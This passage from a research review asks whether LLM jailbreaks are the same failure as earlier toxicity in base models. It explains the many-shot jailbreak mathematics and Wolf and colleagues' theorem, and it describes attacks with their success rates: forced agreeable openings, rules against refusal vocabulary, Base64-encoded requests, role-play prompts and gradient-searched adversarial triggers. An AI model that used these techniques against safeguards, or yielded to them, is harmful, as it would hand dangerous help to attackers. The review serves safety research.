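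Now let training lower the starting odds to 1 to 999. On neutral prompts the unwanted output falls from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, a fiftyfold improvement that would look excellent in any test of average behaviour. But 1.5^17 is about 985 and 1.5^18 about 1,478, so 18 tokens of context are enough to reach even odds. In general the number of tokens is

n = ln(starting odds against) / ln(likelihood ratio per token)

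rounded up. Each further tenfold reduction costs an attacker about six more tokens. Getting the unwanted component down to one in a million would raise the requirement only to 35.

RLHF subtracts a fixed amount from the same sum, and an attacker can offset it by adding more evidence. A reward gap of Δ between the two kinds of answer subtracts Δ/β from the log-odds, and each token of context adds ln 1.5, or about 0.41. In the earlier example Δ/β was 10, which 25 tokens would cancel.

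The result depends just as much on the likelihood ratio. If training lowers the odds to 1 to 999 but also makes the components easier to tell apart, so that each token multiplies the odds by 2.25 instead of 1.5, the attacker needs nine tokens, only one more than the original eight. With a ratio of 1.1, the attacker would need 73.

### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn this picture into a theorem. They measure text in sentences and give each sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem needs three assumptions:

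- The probability of any whole text is w × P₋(text) + (1 − w) × P₊(text), where P₋ is the badly behaved component and its weight w is greater than zero.
- P₋ stays bad whatever the prompt. Its average score never rises above some negative number γ.
- P₋ stays distinguishable from P₊. After any number of sentences sampled from P₋, the next one adds on average more than some fixed amount d to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of P₋.

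Under these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and the prompt has a length of

(ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / d

sentences. The proof constructs the prompt by sampling it from P₋ itself. Each sentence multiplies the odds by at least e^d on average (in the logarithmic sense), until P₋ dominates and the whole model behaves like it. As in the token example, the required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. A behaviour a thousand times rarer needs about 7/d more sentences.

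Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. If the developer puts a fixed instruction to behave well before the user's text, the misaligning prompt must grow in proportion to the length of that instruction. If the system generates n answers and returns the best-behaved one, the attacker needs only (ln n)/d more sentences, which is fewer than two for n = 1,000 and d = 5. Conversation is harder for the attacker because the model's own refusals become part of the context and count as evidence for P₊, so the attacker has to write enough to outweigh them as well.

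They also tested the idea on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of the chat model to show the opposite of agreeableness and used it as a stand-in. They then prompted the original with text sampled from the copy. As the prompt grew, the original's probabilities converged on those of the copy, and its average behaviour turned bad after about three sentences, roughly as the fitted values of w and d predicted. For the behaviours they tried, ln(1/w) was between 18 and 30 and d was between 5 and 20, so the unwanted component could have a weight of less than one in 60 million and still take over within a few sentences.

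An incidental finding may matter more. The estimate of d for the pretrained model, before any alignment, was about a fifth of the chat model's. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so that each hostile sentence is stronger evidence. This is the 2.25 case from the token example. If the conjecture is right, some of the protection that training appears to give disappears when somebody attacks the model.

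However, the experiment is closer to early detoxification than to refusal. The disagreeable persona and the anti-immigration opinions in the second test are both ways of talking that the prompt itself demonstrated. Neither test included a request for help that the model had learned to refuse.

### Who holds which part

Korbak and colleagues apply their formula to both offensive and harmful text, but they wrote before jailbreaks were a topic and make no claim about them. In their introduction, Wolf and colleagues list the adversarial triggers of 2019 and the ChatGPT jailbreaks of 2023 as signs of the same brittleness, much as Lee and colleagues later did. They consider their framework applicable to both pretrained and aligned models.

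Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen make this case most directly in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*. They treat jailbreaks as the means by which attackers induce toxic output, and call safety failure and toxicity elicitation "two views of the same problem". However, they use this definition to set the scope of their survey, and offer no experiment to show that the two have the same cause. The definition also fits jailbreaks that produce abuse better than those that produce polite instructions for a burglary.

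Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), at Anthropic, support a version of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on examples of good answers updates a probability distribution over possible Assistants, and the user's input updates it again. Many-shot jailbreaks fill the prompt with example dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. In this account, those dialogues are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and they stress that models also learn new things after pretraining.

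None of these papers claims that jailbreaks repeat the detoxification failures of 2020. That claim is an inference from the papers taken together, and it depends on whether real chat models weigh context in the way the mixture requires.

### What happens when the context fills with examples

Many-shot jailbreaks are a convenient test because an experimenter can add evidence one example at a time. Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author of the 2024 paper that described the attack, reports that fine-tuning models against it raised the number of examples needed but left the scaling law unchanged. A lower starting weight with the same rate of learning would produce this pattern.

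Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to separate a model's prior on each task from what the model has learned about that task. Their formula has separate terms for the two and predicts how likely the next example becomes after n examples of the same kind. They fitted it to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts that included harmful dialogues. Training had lowered the prior on harmful behaviour but had not stopped the model from picking the behaviour up again from examples. With enough examples, the estimated posterior rose to its ceiling in both versions.

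Arora and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on artificial text from five known sources, then tried to suppress four of them. Fine-tuning on the fifth shifted the prior abruptly once there was enough data, and larger models needed more data. DPO altered the probabilities within every source, even the favoured one, and the formula fitted worse as they applied more DPO. So the claim that training moves only the prior holds better for light fine-tuning than for preference training. They also acknowledge that ordinary non-Bayesian curves fit the data about as well, and they do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

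Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, apply the mixture directly to models that read images as well as text. Their log-odds are a prior plus a term for each harmful example, minus a term for each benign one, with a correction for examples that repeat each other. To check whether two components are the right number, they collected internal states from Qwen3-VL-8B under different prompts and fitted one, two, three and four clusters. Two fitted best by a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters. This is limited support for the mixture, because the experimenters varied the prompts and the clusters may reflect that variation. Two clusters of internal states also don't imply that the output probabilities are a weighted sum of two distributions.

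The best test of the adding-up idea is *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026). Dai and Patel filled the earlier turns of a conversation with up to 128 examples of the assistant complying, some with harmful requests and some with harmless ones, then asked one of 1,404 harmful questions. If the models had learned a general rule that the assistant complies, both kinds of example would have had the same effect, but the effects differed in all four models.

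In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, harmful examples raised compliance while harmless ones lowered it. According to Dai and Patel's fitted curve, 31 harmless examples cut the odds of compliance roughly in half. In OLMo 3.1 32B, harmless examples had no clear effect. The mixture theory can account for the drop if ordinary helpfulness is evidence for a helpful and harmless assistant, which is how Dai and Patel interpret it. But at an earlier training stage of OLMo, before DPO, harmless examples increased harmful compliance. If the hypotheses in the mixture can change between models and between training stages, the theory predicts rather little, even though it can explain a great deal after the fact.

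Dai and Patel also found that the most recent examples carry much more weight than earlier ones. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) uses a similar effect for defence, placing a single safe example at the end of the prompt, which substantially reduces the success of attacks that rely on many harmful ones. In the simplest mixture, by contrast, an example's effect doesn't depend on its position, and one refusal should cancel only a few harmful dialogues. That paper instead describes the attack as a kind of temporary training that happens as the model reads the prompt. Other defence work, such as *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), keeps the Bayesian description. On both accounts context shifts the model's behaviour by degrees, which is most of what the case for a single failure needs.

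### Three weak points in the argument

The theorem proves that a misaligning prompt exists and bounds its length, but it doesn't prove that an attacker can find it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^85 strings of 18 tokens. Wolf and colleagues partly address this by also proving that most sufficiently long prompts sampled from P₋, the unwanted component, will work, so the attacker needs only typical text from that component. Toxic text is easy to find, but it is less obvious what to write for a chat model. Wolf and colleagues had to fine-tune a copy of the target to get their prompts, which is possible only for someone with the weights or a good substitute. Many-shot jailbreaks show that text in the style of a compliant assistant can work, but the theorem didn't predict this.

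A more basic difficulty is that a trained model may not be the kind of mixture the theorem requires. Wolf and colleagues point out that any distribution can be split into two parts, but the theorem needs a part that stays bad under every prompt and keeps a fixed weight. A model might instead insert an insult into one reply in a thousand, at random, regardless of what came before. No prompt could make the insult more likely, but sampling a few thousand replies would still produce it. Of the two routes by which toxicity returned in 2020, repeated sampling therefore defeats any safeguard that leaves bad behaviour some probability, while context defeats only those under which bad behaviour in the prompt predicts more of it. Base models have that property because web text has it. Chat training typically optimizes replies and not the user's text, so a chat model need not treat the whole conversation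 as a sample from one of two sources.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves an impossibility result without assuming a mixture. Its proof treats the model's behaviour as an analytic function of the input, one so smooth that its values on any small region determine it everywhere in a connected space. If the ideal behaviour on harmful inputs and the ideal behaviour on harmless ones are different functions, one model can't match both exactly. The assumption is mild, but the conclusion is weak, because the proof would still hold if the model missed both ideals by a margin too small for anyone to notice.

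The third weakness is the most likely to matter in practice. The worked example kept the reward gap Δ constant, so enough evidence always overcame it. But a reward model scores each answer together with its prompt, so Δ can grow as the prompt becomes more suspicious. A chat model could learn to refuse a request more firmly after a hundred dialogues about poisons and bombs. The formula for π\* already allows this because it applies to each prompt separately. A detoxified GPT-2 had little chance to learn this behavior, because the methods of that period mostly judged the text itself and not what a user was trying to do.

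GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, may be an example. In Dai and Patel's experiments, its compliance stayed low and nearly flat however many harmful examples they added. They suspect that OpenAI had trained it against many-shot attacks. The mixture could also explain the result if the starting odds are so low that 128 examples don't reach the threshold. The experiment can't exclude this explanation, but longer prompts might, since steadily rising log-odds of compliance would favour the mixture and falling ones would favour learned caution.

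Some developers assume that training leaves rare failures and try to make them rarer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a second model to find low-reward answers, then lowers the probability that the first model gives them. In small-scale tests, this gave a better trade-off between average quality and rare bad outputs than other reinforcement learning methods, and made the model somewhat more resistant to attacks. But if the logarithmic relationship in Wolf and colleagues' theorem holds here, even a thousandfold reduction in the probability of bad outputs adds only 17 or 18 tokens to the length of the attack prompt in the worked example. A larger gain would have to come from reducing how much hostile context affects the model.

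## The case that refusal fails in its own way

Between 2020 and 2022, developers went from trying to keep toxic text out of their models' continuations to asking the models to judge requests. The case for treating refusal failures as a separate problem is that this change created new ways to fail. The comparison with detoxification is mostly an inference from Wei and colleagues' work on jailbreaks and from earlier papers on chatbots and InstructGPT.

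### Chatbots and hostile users

A chatbot has to reply to whatever a person types, and some people type abuse to see how it responds. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, studied this problem with Facebook's BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit conversations and then on dialogues between paid crowdworkers. They doubted that cleaner training data would be enough, because a model trained without any abuse has no example of a good reply to it, and chatbots of the time tended to copy or agree with the message they were answering.

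Their main system put a classifier around the chatbot to check both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If the classifier flagged either one, the system changed the subject with a stock sentence proposing a topic picked at random from a list of 1,087 safe ones. In one test dialogue, a user described going to the park to take people's things when they weren't looking. The plain chatbot replied that this sounded like a lot of fun, while the version with the classifier suggested talking about Cheetos.

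Another design trained this behaviour into the model's weights. The researchers ran the classifier over the training conversations, and wherever it flagged the last message or the reply, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. They then trained the model on the altered conversations in the ordinary way. Refusal training is much the same, since it also teaches a model to deflect certain inputs.

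To test these systems, crowdworkers tried to provoke several versions of the chatbot into offensive replies. The researchers took 180 of these conversations, had each system write the next reply, and asked three people to judge it. The judges found 55.0 percent of the plain chatbot's replies acceptable. Retraining on altered conversations raised this to 75.6 percent, and using the same classifier at run time raised it to 87.2 percent. A classifier also trained on the crowdworkers' attacks reached 94.4 percent. Because all the systems responded to the same recorded attacks, the figures don't show how well the best one would have resisted people who adapted to it.

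Steering the style of the output did much less. In a smaller model, a control token for a calm style cut the share of replies that a classifier flagged from 16.1 to 3.8 percent on ordinary Reddit conversations. It didn't help on the hostile conversations, where the judges accepted 60.0 percent of replies with the token and 62.2 percent without it. A system that also checked the user's message did better than this method, which resembles detoxification, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of checking the message from that of checking the reply.

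In this work, "unsafe" still mostly meant offensive. The safety classifier flagged only 9.61 percent of examples in which crowdworkers discussed politics, religion, drugs, medical questions or sex and relationships. Xu, Ju and colleagues therefore built a separate classifier for sensitive topics. Adding it to their best system raised the share of acceptable replies from 94.4 to 96.6 percent, a difference of about four replies across 180 conversations.

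Polite questions could still draw unsafe replies. When a user asked whether it had a least favourite country, even the chatbot with the classifier trained on attacks replied that it lived in the US and hated it there. Crowdworkers also drew more unsafe replies after the researchers advised them to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of swearing. But offensive messages were about two and a half times as effective as inoffensive ones at drawing an offensive reply, so in 2020 toxic context was still the easier route to toxic text.

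### What following instructions did to toxicity

Unlike BlenderBot, which made conversation, InstructGPT followed instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues measured how this affected toxicity. They took 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, spread evenly across the range of toxicity. The models continued each prompt with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to use "maximally biased and offensive language". The table gives the average Perspective score for the 175-billion-parameter versions. Each average uses one continuation per prompt, so it can't be compared with the worst-of-25 figures from 2020.

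| Model | No instruction | Respectful | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on example answers | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| The same with RLHF | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.427 |
| InstructGPT (RLHF with pretraining text mixed in) | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3. Its toxicity score was 16 percent lower than GPT-3's when the instruction was to be respectful and 40 percent higher when it was to be offensive. Human raters also found an improvement with the respectful instruction but none without it.

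The gap between a model's scores under the respectful and offensive instructions measures how much the instructions affect it. The gap was 0.052 for GPT-3, 0.057 after fine-tuning on example answers and 0.204 for InstructGPT, so nearly all of the increase came with reinforcement learning. Size also mattered, since the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 0.512 under the offensive instruction, the highest score of any model in the study, compared with 0.263 for the 1.3-billion-parameter version.

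Instructions that ask for offensive language had a similar kind of effect on GPT-3 and InstructGPT, but a much larger one on InstructGPT. Someone who believes in a single failure can fairly object that an instruction is just more context, since GPT-3's score also rose and Schick and colleagues had already made GPT-2 more toxic with an introductory sentence. But compared with no instruction, the offensive one raised GPT-3's score by 0.054 and InstructGPT's by 0.166, although the two models started from almost the same level. RLHF had left default toxicity almost unchanged while making the increase on request about three times as large, which nothing in the detoxification experiments of 2019 to 2021 had done.

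These results don't show a jailbreak, because OpenAI hadn't trained the model to decline such requests. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, and they called the resulting obedience perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. They left refusal to later work, noting as one difficulty that harm depends on how the output is used. Toxic text, for example, can be useful for training a toxicity detector.

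Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added harmlessness to the training itself. They updated their models about once a week with fresh human feedback. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from the same company, Anthropic, describes how workers produced that feedback. For helpfulness, they compared two responses to a prompt and picked the more helpful one. For harmlessness, they wrote prompts likely to elicit something harmful and picked the less harmful response. A model trained on both sets of comparisons was significantly more harmless than one trained on the helpfulness comparisons alone.

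A model trained this way has learned from two sets of judgments that can conflict. If a user asks for help with a burglary, a detailed answer is more helpful, but a refusal is more harmless. Bai and colleagues analyzed competing objectives a year before Wei and colleagues used the term to explain jailbreaks.

### A constraint on text and a choice about requests

Detoxification applies one standard to every prompt. If T(y) is the toxicity score of a continuation y, the aim is roughly

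P(T(y) ≥ 0.5 | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x

with ε as small as possible. The prompt affects how hard the standard is to meet, but not what the standard is. A model that always returned a blank page would meet it perfectly.

With refusal, the right behaviour depends on the request. Let h(x) be the probability that the model declines request x. Training aims for an h(x) close to 1 if the request is harmful and close to 0 if it isn't, so a blank page would be wrong for every harmless request. The model's replies can then be written as

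p(y | x) = h(x) × p_decline(y | x) + (1 − h(x)) × p_answer(y | x)

where p_decline is the distribution of its refusals and p_answer that of its other replies. This is only bookkeeping, since anyone can sort a model's replies into two piles. It doesn't imply that the network has separate internal signals for harm and refusal, which only experiments on the network can show.

Suppose a model declines a burglary question 99 percent of the time and gives usable instructions in 90 percent of its other replies. It then helps the burglar in 0.9 percent of tries. If a new wording lowers the refusal rate to 50 percent, the model helps in 45 percent of tries, even though its answers are no more harmful than before.

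The formula looks like the mixture in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, so a defender of the single-failure view could treat the drop in h as another shift in the odds. But the two views differ on what should cause the drop. In the mixture, an attacker has to supply text more typical of the badly behaved component. If refusal is a choice about requests, text that looks nothing like harmful compliance might also work, such as a rule about wording or a change of alphabet.

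The two standards also give different results in ordinary cases. The table below classifies exchanges by wording and purpose. Its entries follow from the definitions and are not measurements.

| Wording | Purpose | Example | Toxicity filter on the reply | Refusal-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting | Harmful | A user wants a string of slurs to send to a neighbour | Blocks it | Should decline |
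| Insulting | Harmless | A moderator asks what a slur in a reported comment means | Probably blocks it, if the explanation repeats the slur | Should answer, but may decline |
| Polite | Harmful | A user politely asks how to break into a house | Lets it through | Should decline |
| Polite | Harmless | A user asks how long to let bread dough rise | Lets it through | Should answer |

The two safeguards give the same result for the neighbour and the bread but differ on the burglary. A better toxicity classifier wouldn't help there, because it would correctly give clear, polite instructions a low score. The moderator's request is difficult for both safeguards. A filter reacts to the slur in the reply, while a chat model may refuse because of the slur in the question. Researchers now measure this second error with over-refusal tests.

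The burglary case is the strongest reason to think that jailbreaks are a different problem. A detoxified GPT-2 that wrote polite burglary instructions would not have counted as a failure by the standard of its time. Many of the texts that people now obtain through jailbreaks were outside the scope of detoxification. But this shows only that the two safeguards have different targets. The same methods might still defeat both, so the argument also needs evidence about how jailbreaks work.

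### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two causes. One, which they call competing objectives, comes from training a single model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. An attacker exploits this by writing a prompt for which the safe response would be either an unlikely continuation of the text or a failure to follow instructions.

One such attack asks the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so a model trained to follow instructions tends to obey it. After that opening, a refusal is unlikely, because few texts in the pretraining data agree enthusiastically and then decline. Another attack sets style rules that exclude the usual vocabulary of refusals, such as apologies and words like "cannot". The most likely openings that remain are those that begin an answer.

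To test their explanation, Wei and colleagues tried 30 jailbreak methods, including controls, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. The 32 harmful requests were the same as or similar to ones OpenAI and Anthropic had used to look for weaknesses. They set the models to always pick the most likely token and sorted the replies by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. Without any attack, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 requests (3 percent) and Claude answered none.

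With GPT-4, asking for an agreeable opening worked on 7 of the 32 requests (22 percent), while the control, asking for a plain "Hello!", worked on 2 (6 percent). The rules against refusal vocabulary worked on 8 (25 percent), while their control, the same rules reversed to encourage apologies, worked on none. The difference between the openings could be due to chance, but the difference between the rules is hard to explain that way. Evidently a long list of instructions isn't enough, and what the instructions ask for makes a difference.

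These attacks depend on the model following instructions. A detoxified GPT-2 had not been trained to be helpful, so nobody could turn that training against its safeguard. If a user had typed a list of rules about apologies, GPT-2 would probably have continued the list. This is the clearest difference between the two failures. The InstructGPT scores are consistent with it, because the training that made the model more useful also made it more responsive to requests for abusive text.

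However, only part of the explanation is new. Wei and colleagues count text prediction among the objectives that compete with safety, and GPT-2 was trained to predict text too. Fluency already conflicted with politeness in the prompts that break off after "full of" and in PPLM, which needed a KL penalty to keep its text fluent. The attack with the agreeable opening requires a chat model to obey the instruction, but base models also tend to continue a text in the way it began.

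Wei and colleagues trace the problem to the RLHF objective. In the version used for InstructGPT, the reward competes with the usual KL penalty and with a bonus for still predicting pretraining text well. They argue that safety can only be traded off against the other terms, however large the model or dataset. Bai and colleagues had found that the reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times the divergence, which suggests that the trade-off gets steeper as training goes on. This is close to the argument for a single failure. Competing objectives thus combine an old conflict, between safety and likely text, with a new one, between safety and obedience.

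It is unclear how much each conflict contributes. Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights or training data of the models they attacked, and they describe their evidence as indirect. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) adds more indirect evidence, reporting that a fictional or professional frame shifts models from safety towards completing the task. Its success rate on misinformation requests ranged from 33.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 100 percent for GPT-4. That result is compatible with either conflict, because a story is both a task to complete and a context in which certain text becomes likely.

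### Inputs that safety training missed

The other cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it has never learned to refuse. The standard example is Base64, a scheme that turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits. When Wei and colleagues encoded the requests in Base64 and asked for answers in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34 percent of them and Claude 38 percent. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3 percent, and 91 percent of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding.

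Greater ability can therefore make a model less safe if safety training doesn't keep up. Wei and colleagues conclude that a safeguard needs to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects. For instance, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag an answer encoded in it.

Training a model against known attacks did not protect it from others. A popular role-play prompt from a jailbreak-sharing website worked on 75 percent of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. Claude also refused a harmless request when it came with the same prompt, so it seems to have learned to recognize the prompt itself. Yet for each request, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded against Claude, and the same was true of GPT-4. On 317 further requests that neither model would normally answer, at least one of the three best attacks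 worked 96 percent of the time with GPT-4 and 99 percent with Claude.

Mismatched generalization, unlike the conflict with obedience, did not begin with chat models. Detoxified models also met inputs that their training had left out. GPT-2 trained on non-toxic documents had seen hardly any hostile openings followed by civil continuations, and it did badly on hostile openings. Xu, Ju and colleagues described the same gap in chatbots that learn only from clean text, and their classifiers had it too. One classifier trained on offensive comments written by people scored 61.0 at spotting offensive messages in the crowdworkers' attacks, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. A larger one also trained on such attacks scored 80.8. The remedy was to collect attacks and retrain, as chat model developers did later.

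On this evidence, mismatched generalization looks more like a continuation of the earlier problem than a new kind of failure. The gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers already existed in 2020, but it can be much larger now. The inputs left uncovered in 2020 were mostly hostile or awkward in content. A user could hardly have got an instruction past GPT-2's safety training by writing it in a cipher, because GPT-2 followed neither instructions nor ciphers reliably. A modern chat model reads dozens of languages, file formats and encodings, and a request can arrive in any of them.

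Methods such as DExperts adjust every token the model produces, so they apply at least weakly to any prompt, even if the component that detects toxicity fails on unfamiliar text. With refusal training, by contrast, if nothing in an encoded request resembles the requests the model learned to decline, it may answer as readily as if it had received no safety training on that subject.

Researchers still sort attacks by the two causes, as *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) does, but the strongest attacks exploit both. The attack that worked best against GPT-4 in 2023, with a 94 percent success rate, combined an agreeable opening, rules against refusal vocabulary, Base64 and several formatting constraints. It is hard to tell from its success how much each cause contributed. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in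 GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) likewise concludes that jailbreaks exploit several mechanisms rather than one loophole.

Later tests have the same difficulty. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found that one technique got past the safeguards of GPT-OSS-20B in one of seven categories of harm, and in five when they combined it with another technique. They take this as evidence of mismatched generalization, arguing that safety training had covered the techniques singly but not together. But each added technique also gives the model another instruction to obey, so competing objectives would explain the result about as well. The study tested a single model with ten prompts per category, which is too little data to tell which explanation is right.

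*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) separates the causes somewhat better. It found that attacks using ciphers or little-used languages often produced much less useful answers than the low refusal rates suggested, probably because the models work less well in those forms. Attacks based on competing objectives were more uniform. A low refusal rate can thus overstate the danger of an encoded attack, at least until models become as fluent in the encoding as they are in English. Wei and colleagues' results have this weakness, since they counted any on-topic reply as a success. The detoxification experiments didn't, because an insult counts as toxic even when it is badly written.

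### When the user lies about the purpose

Users can lie about their purpose to a model that tries to judge it, a weakness that a toxicity score doesn't have. A burglar and someone who has lost the key to their own front door may ask the same polite question about opening a lock. If their messages are identical, no amount of training on messages can teach a model to tell them apart.

People disagree about how many jailbreaks work by deceiving the model. A forum post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, argues that most reveal a worse problem than gullibility. It covers only plainly harmful requests that no trainer would have rewarded a model for answering. Models still comply when these requests are written in another language, in the past tense or inside a data file, none of which would confuse a person who understood why the request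 was wrong. The post concludes that training has taught the models narrow stand-ins for the rule against helping people to cause serious harm.

A commenter replies that a significant number of jailbreaks invent circumstances in which helping would be right. In those cases, the model has applied a reasonable rule to a false story. Another commenter suspects that most jailbreaks are closer to gibberish and don't persuade the model of anything. Neither gives a count, though one could be made from collections of jailbreaks that people have actually used.

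The deceptive cases have no real counterpart in detoxification. A story could lead GPT-2 to swear, but only by making swearwords likely, as dialogue from an angry character would. It could not make the swearing acceptable, because the toxicity score did not depend on the reason for it. A chat model's response has to depend on the user's reasons if it is to help the locked-out owner or the moderator, and any method of accepting honest reasons will sometimes accept false ones. Preventing this completely would mean ignoring reasons, which would cause more over-refusal.

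OpenAI's safe-completions make this judgment less important, because the penalty depends on how harmful the reply is. Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-5, which had this training, was safer than o3 on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and that its remaining failures were less severe. A false excuse helps an attacker less if the model withholds the most dangerous details from everybody. This training evaluates the output, as detoxification did, but by its consequences rather than its wording. The newer method in *ALTSTEER* still separates requests to answer from requests to decline, but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the replies that decline.

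## Whether the same attacks work on both kinds of model

Researchers can use adversarial triggers to compare base and chat models directly, because they can run the same automatic search on any model whose weights they have.

### A trigger for racist text in GPT-2

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng et al., 2019) proposed an automatic search for triggers. The search starts from a meaningless string and uses the gradient to estimate which token swaps would most raise the probability of the target output. It keeps the best swaps and repeats. For GPT-2, the target was racist text in general, and thirty short racist statements were enough to represent it.

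The search ran on the smallest GPT-2, which the paper lists at 117 million parameters. It returned six tokens that read as nonsense except for the last word, the name of a racial group. In a sample of 100 continuations, 63 percent contained an explicitly racist statement, compared with 2 percent when the prompt was only the group's name. The same six tokens also worked on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, which the search had never used, and 58 percent of that model's continuations contained such a statement.

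A successful search does not by itself show that a safeguard has failed. GPT-2 had no safeguard in this experiment, and the same kind of search also works on models that don't generate text. Adding three nonsense words to the start of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 percent.

Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, tested how much of the GPT-2 trigger's effect came from its meaning. Only 6 of the 24 possible orders of its four words produced coherent racist text, and 5 of those 6 ended with the group's name. Replacing the name with another ethnic or religious group, or with a nationality, produced offensive text about the new group. When the researchers tried 100 random English words in its place, only 5 led to problematic output. Removing words from the front of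 the trigger made racist text less frequent.

So the effect needed both the last word, which gave the model a subject, and the nonsense before it, which seems to have supplied the hostility. Subhash and colleagues suggest that the trigger works as a rough summary of the racist text used in the search. In support, they found that GPT-2's internal vectors for the trigger were closer to those for racist sentences than to those for other sentences, including positive ones about the same groups. Triggers for anti-vaccination and flat-Earth text were less precise. Their vectors were also close to those for sentences arguing the opposite, and GPT-2 sometimes continued them by defending vaccination or a round Earth.

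The evidence is limited, because the word-swapping tests used a single trigger and the distances come from a heavily compressed version of the vectors. But if the explanation is right, the trigger is an unusual form of hostile context, with much the same effect as the angry half-sentences in RealToxicityPrompts. That fits the single-failure view of base models well, but it gives little reason to expect the same string to change whether a chat model refuses a request.

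### One toxic target, three models

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried to make a base model and a chat model produce the same kind of toxic text. They chose toxic words over dangerous instructions because a program can check for a word. Each test case paired a harmless conversation with a toxic phrase of one to three tokens, and the attack succeeded if the phrase appeared anywhere in the model's reply. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to the user's message but could not change the marker that opens the model's turn.

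The three models were GPT-2, Meta's LLaMA and Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues describe LLaMA as trained to chat but with no explicit attempt at alignment. They count Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned into an assistant, as aligned against toxic output. They tried two existing search methods, GBDA and the stronger ARCA, which generalizes the 2019 search. The table gives the attack success rates.

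| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after the question | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

With the trigger tokens before the question, the score fell from 67 percent on GPT-2 to 6 percent on Vicuna. LLaMA, which had no explicit alignment training, scored even lower, so something other than alignment must explain most of the drop. Perhaps it was the newer model's size or its better grasp of the question that came between the trigger and the reply, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

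The results with the tokens after the question are more informative. LLaMA's rate jumped to 61 percent, while Vicuna's hardly moved. Since Vicuna is a fine-tuned LLaMA, the 53-point gap must come from the fine-tuning, but it is unclear which part of the fine-tuning helped. Vicuna may have learned to avoid toxic words, which would count as a safeguard in the usual sense, or it may only have learned to answer a question and ignore the gibberish attached to it, which would not.

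### Inputs that the searches missed

A low success rate can mean that a model resists attacks or that the search is bad at finding them. To tell these apart, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They took fragments of Wikipedia text, placed up to a million different prefixes in front of each one, and recorded GPT-2's next token. GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", for example, but a few unusual prefixes make it produce something else. The researchers then chose next tokens that appeared for about one in a million prefixes and tested whether each search method could find any prefix that produced them.

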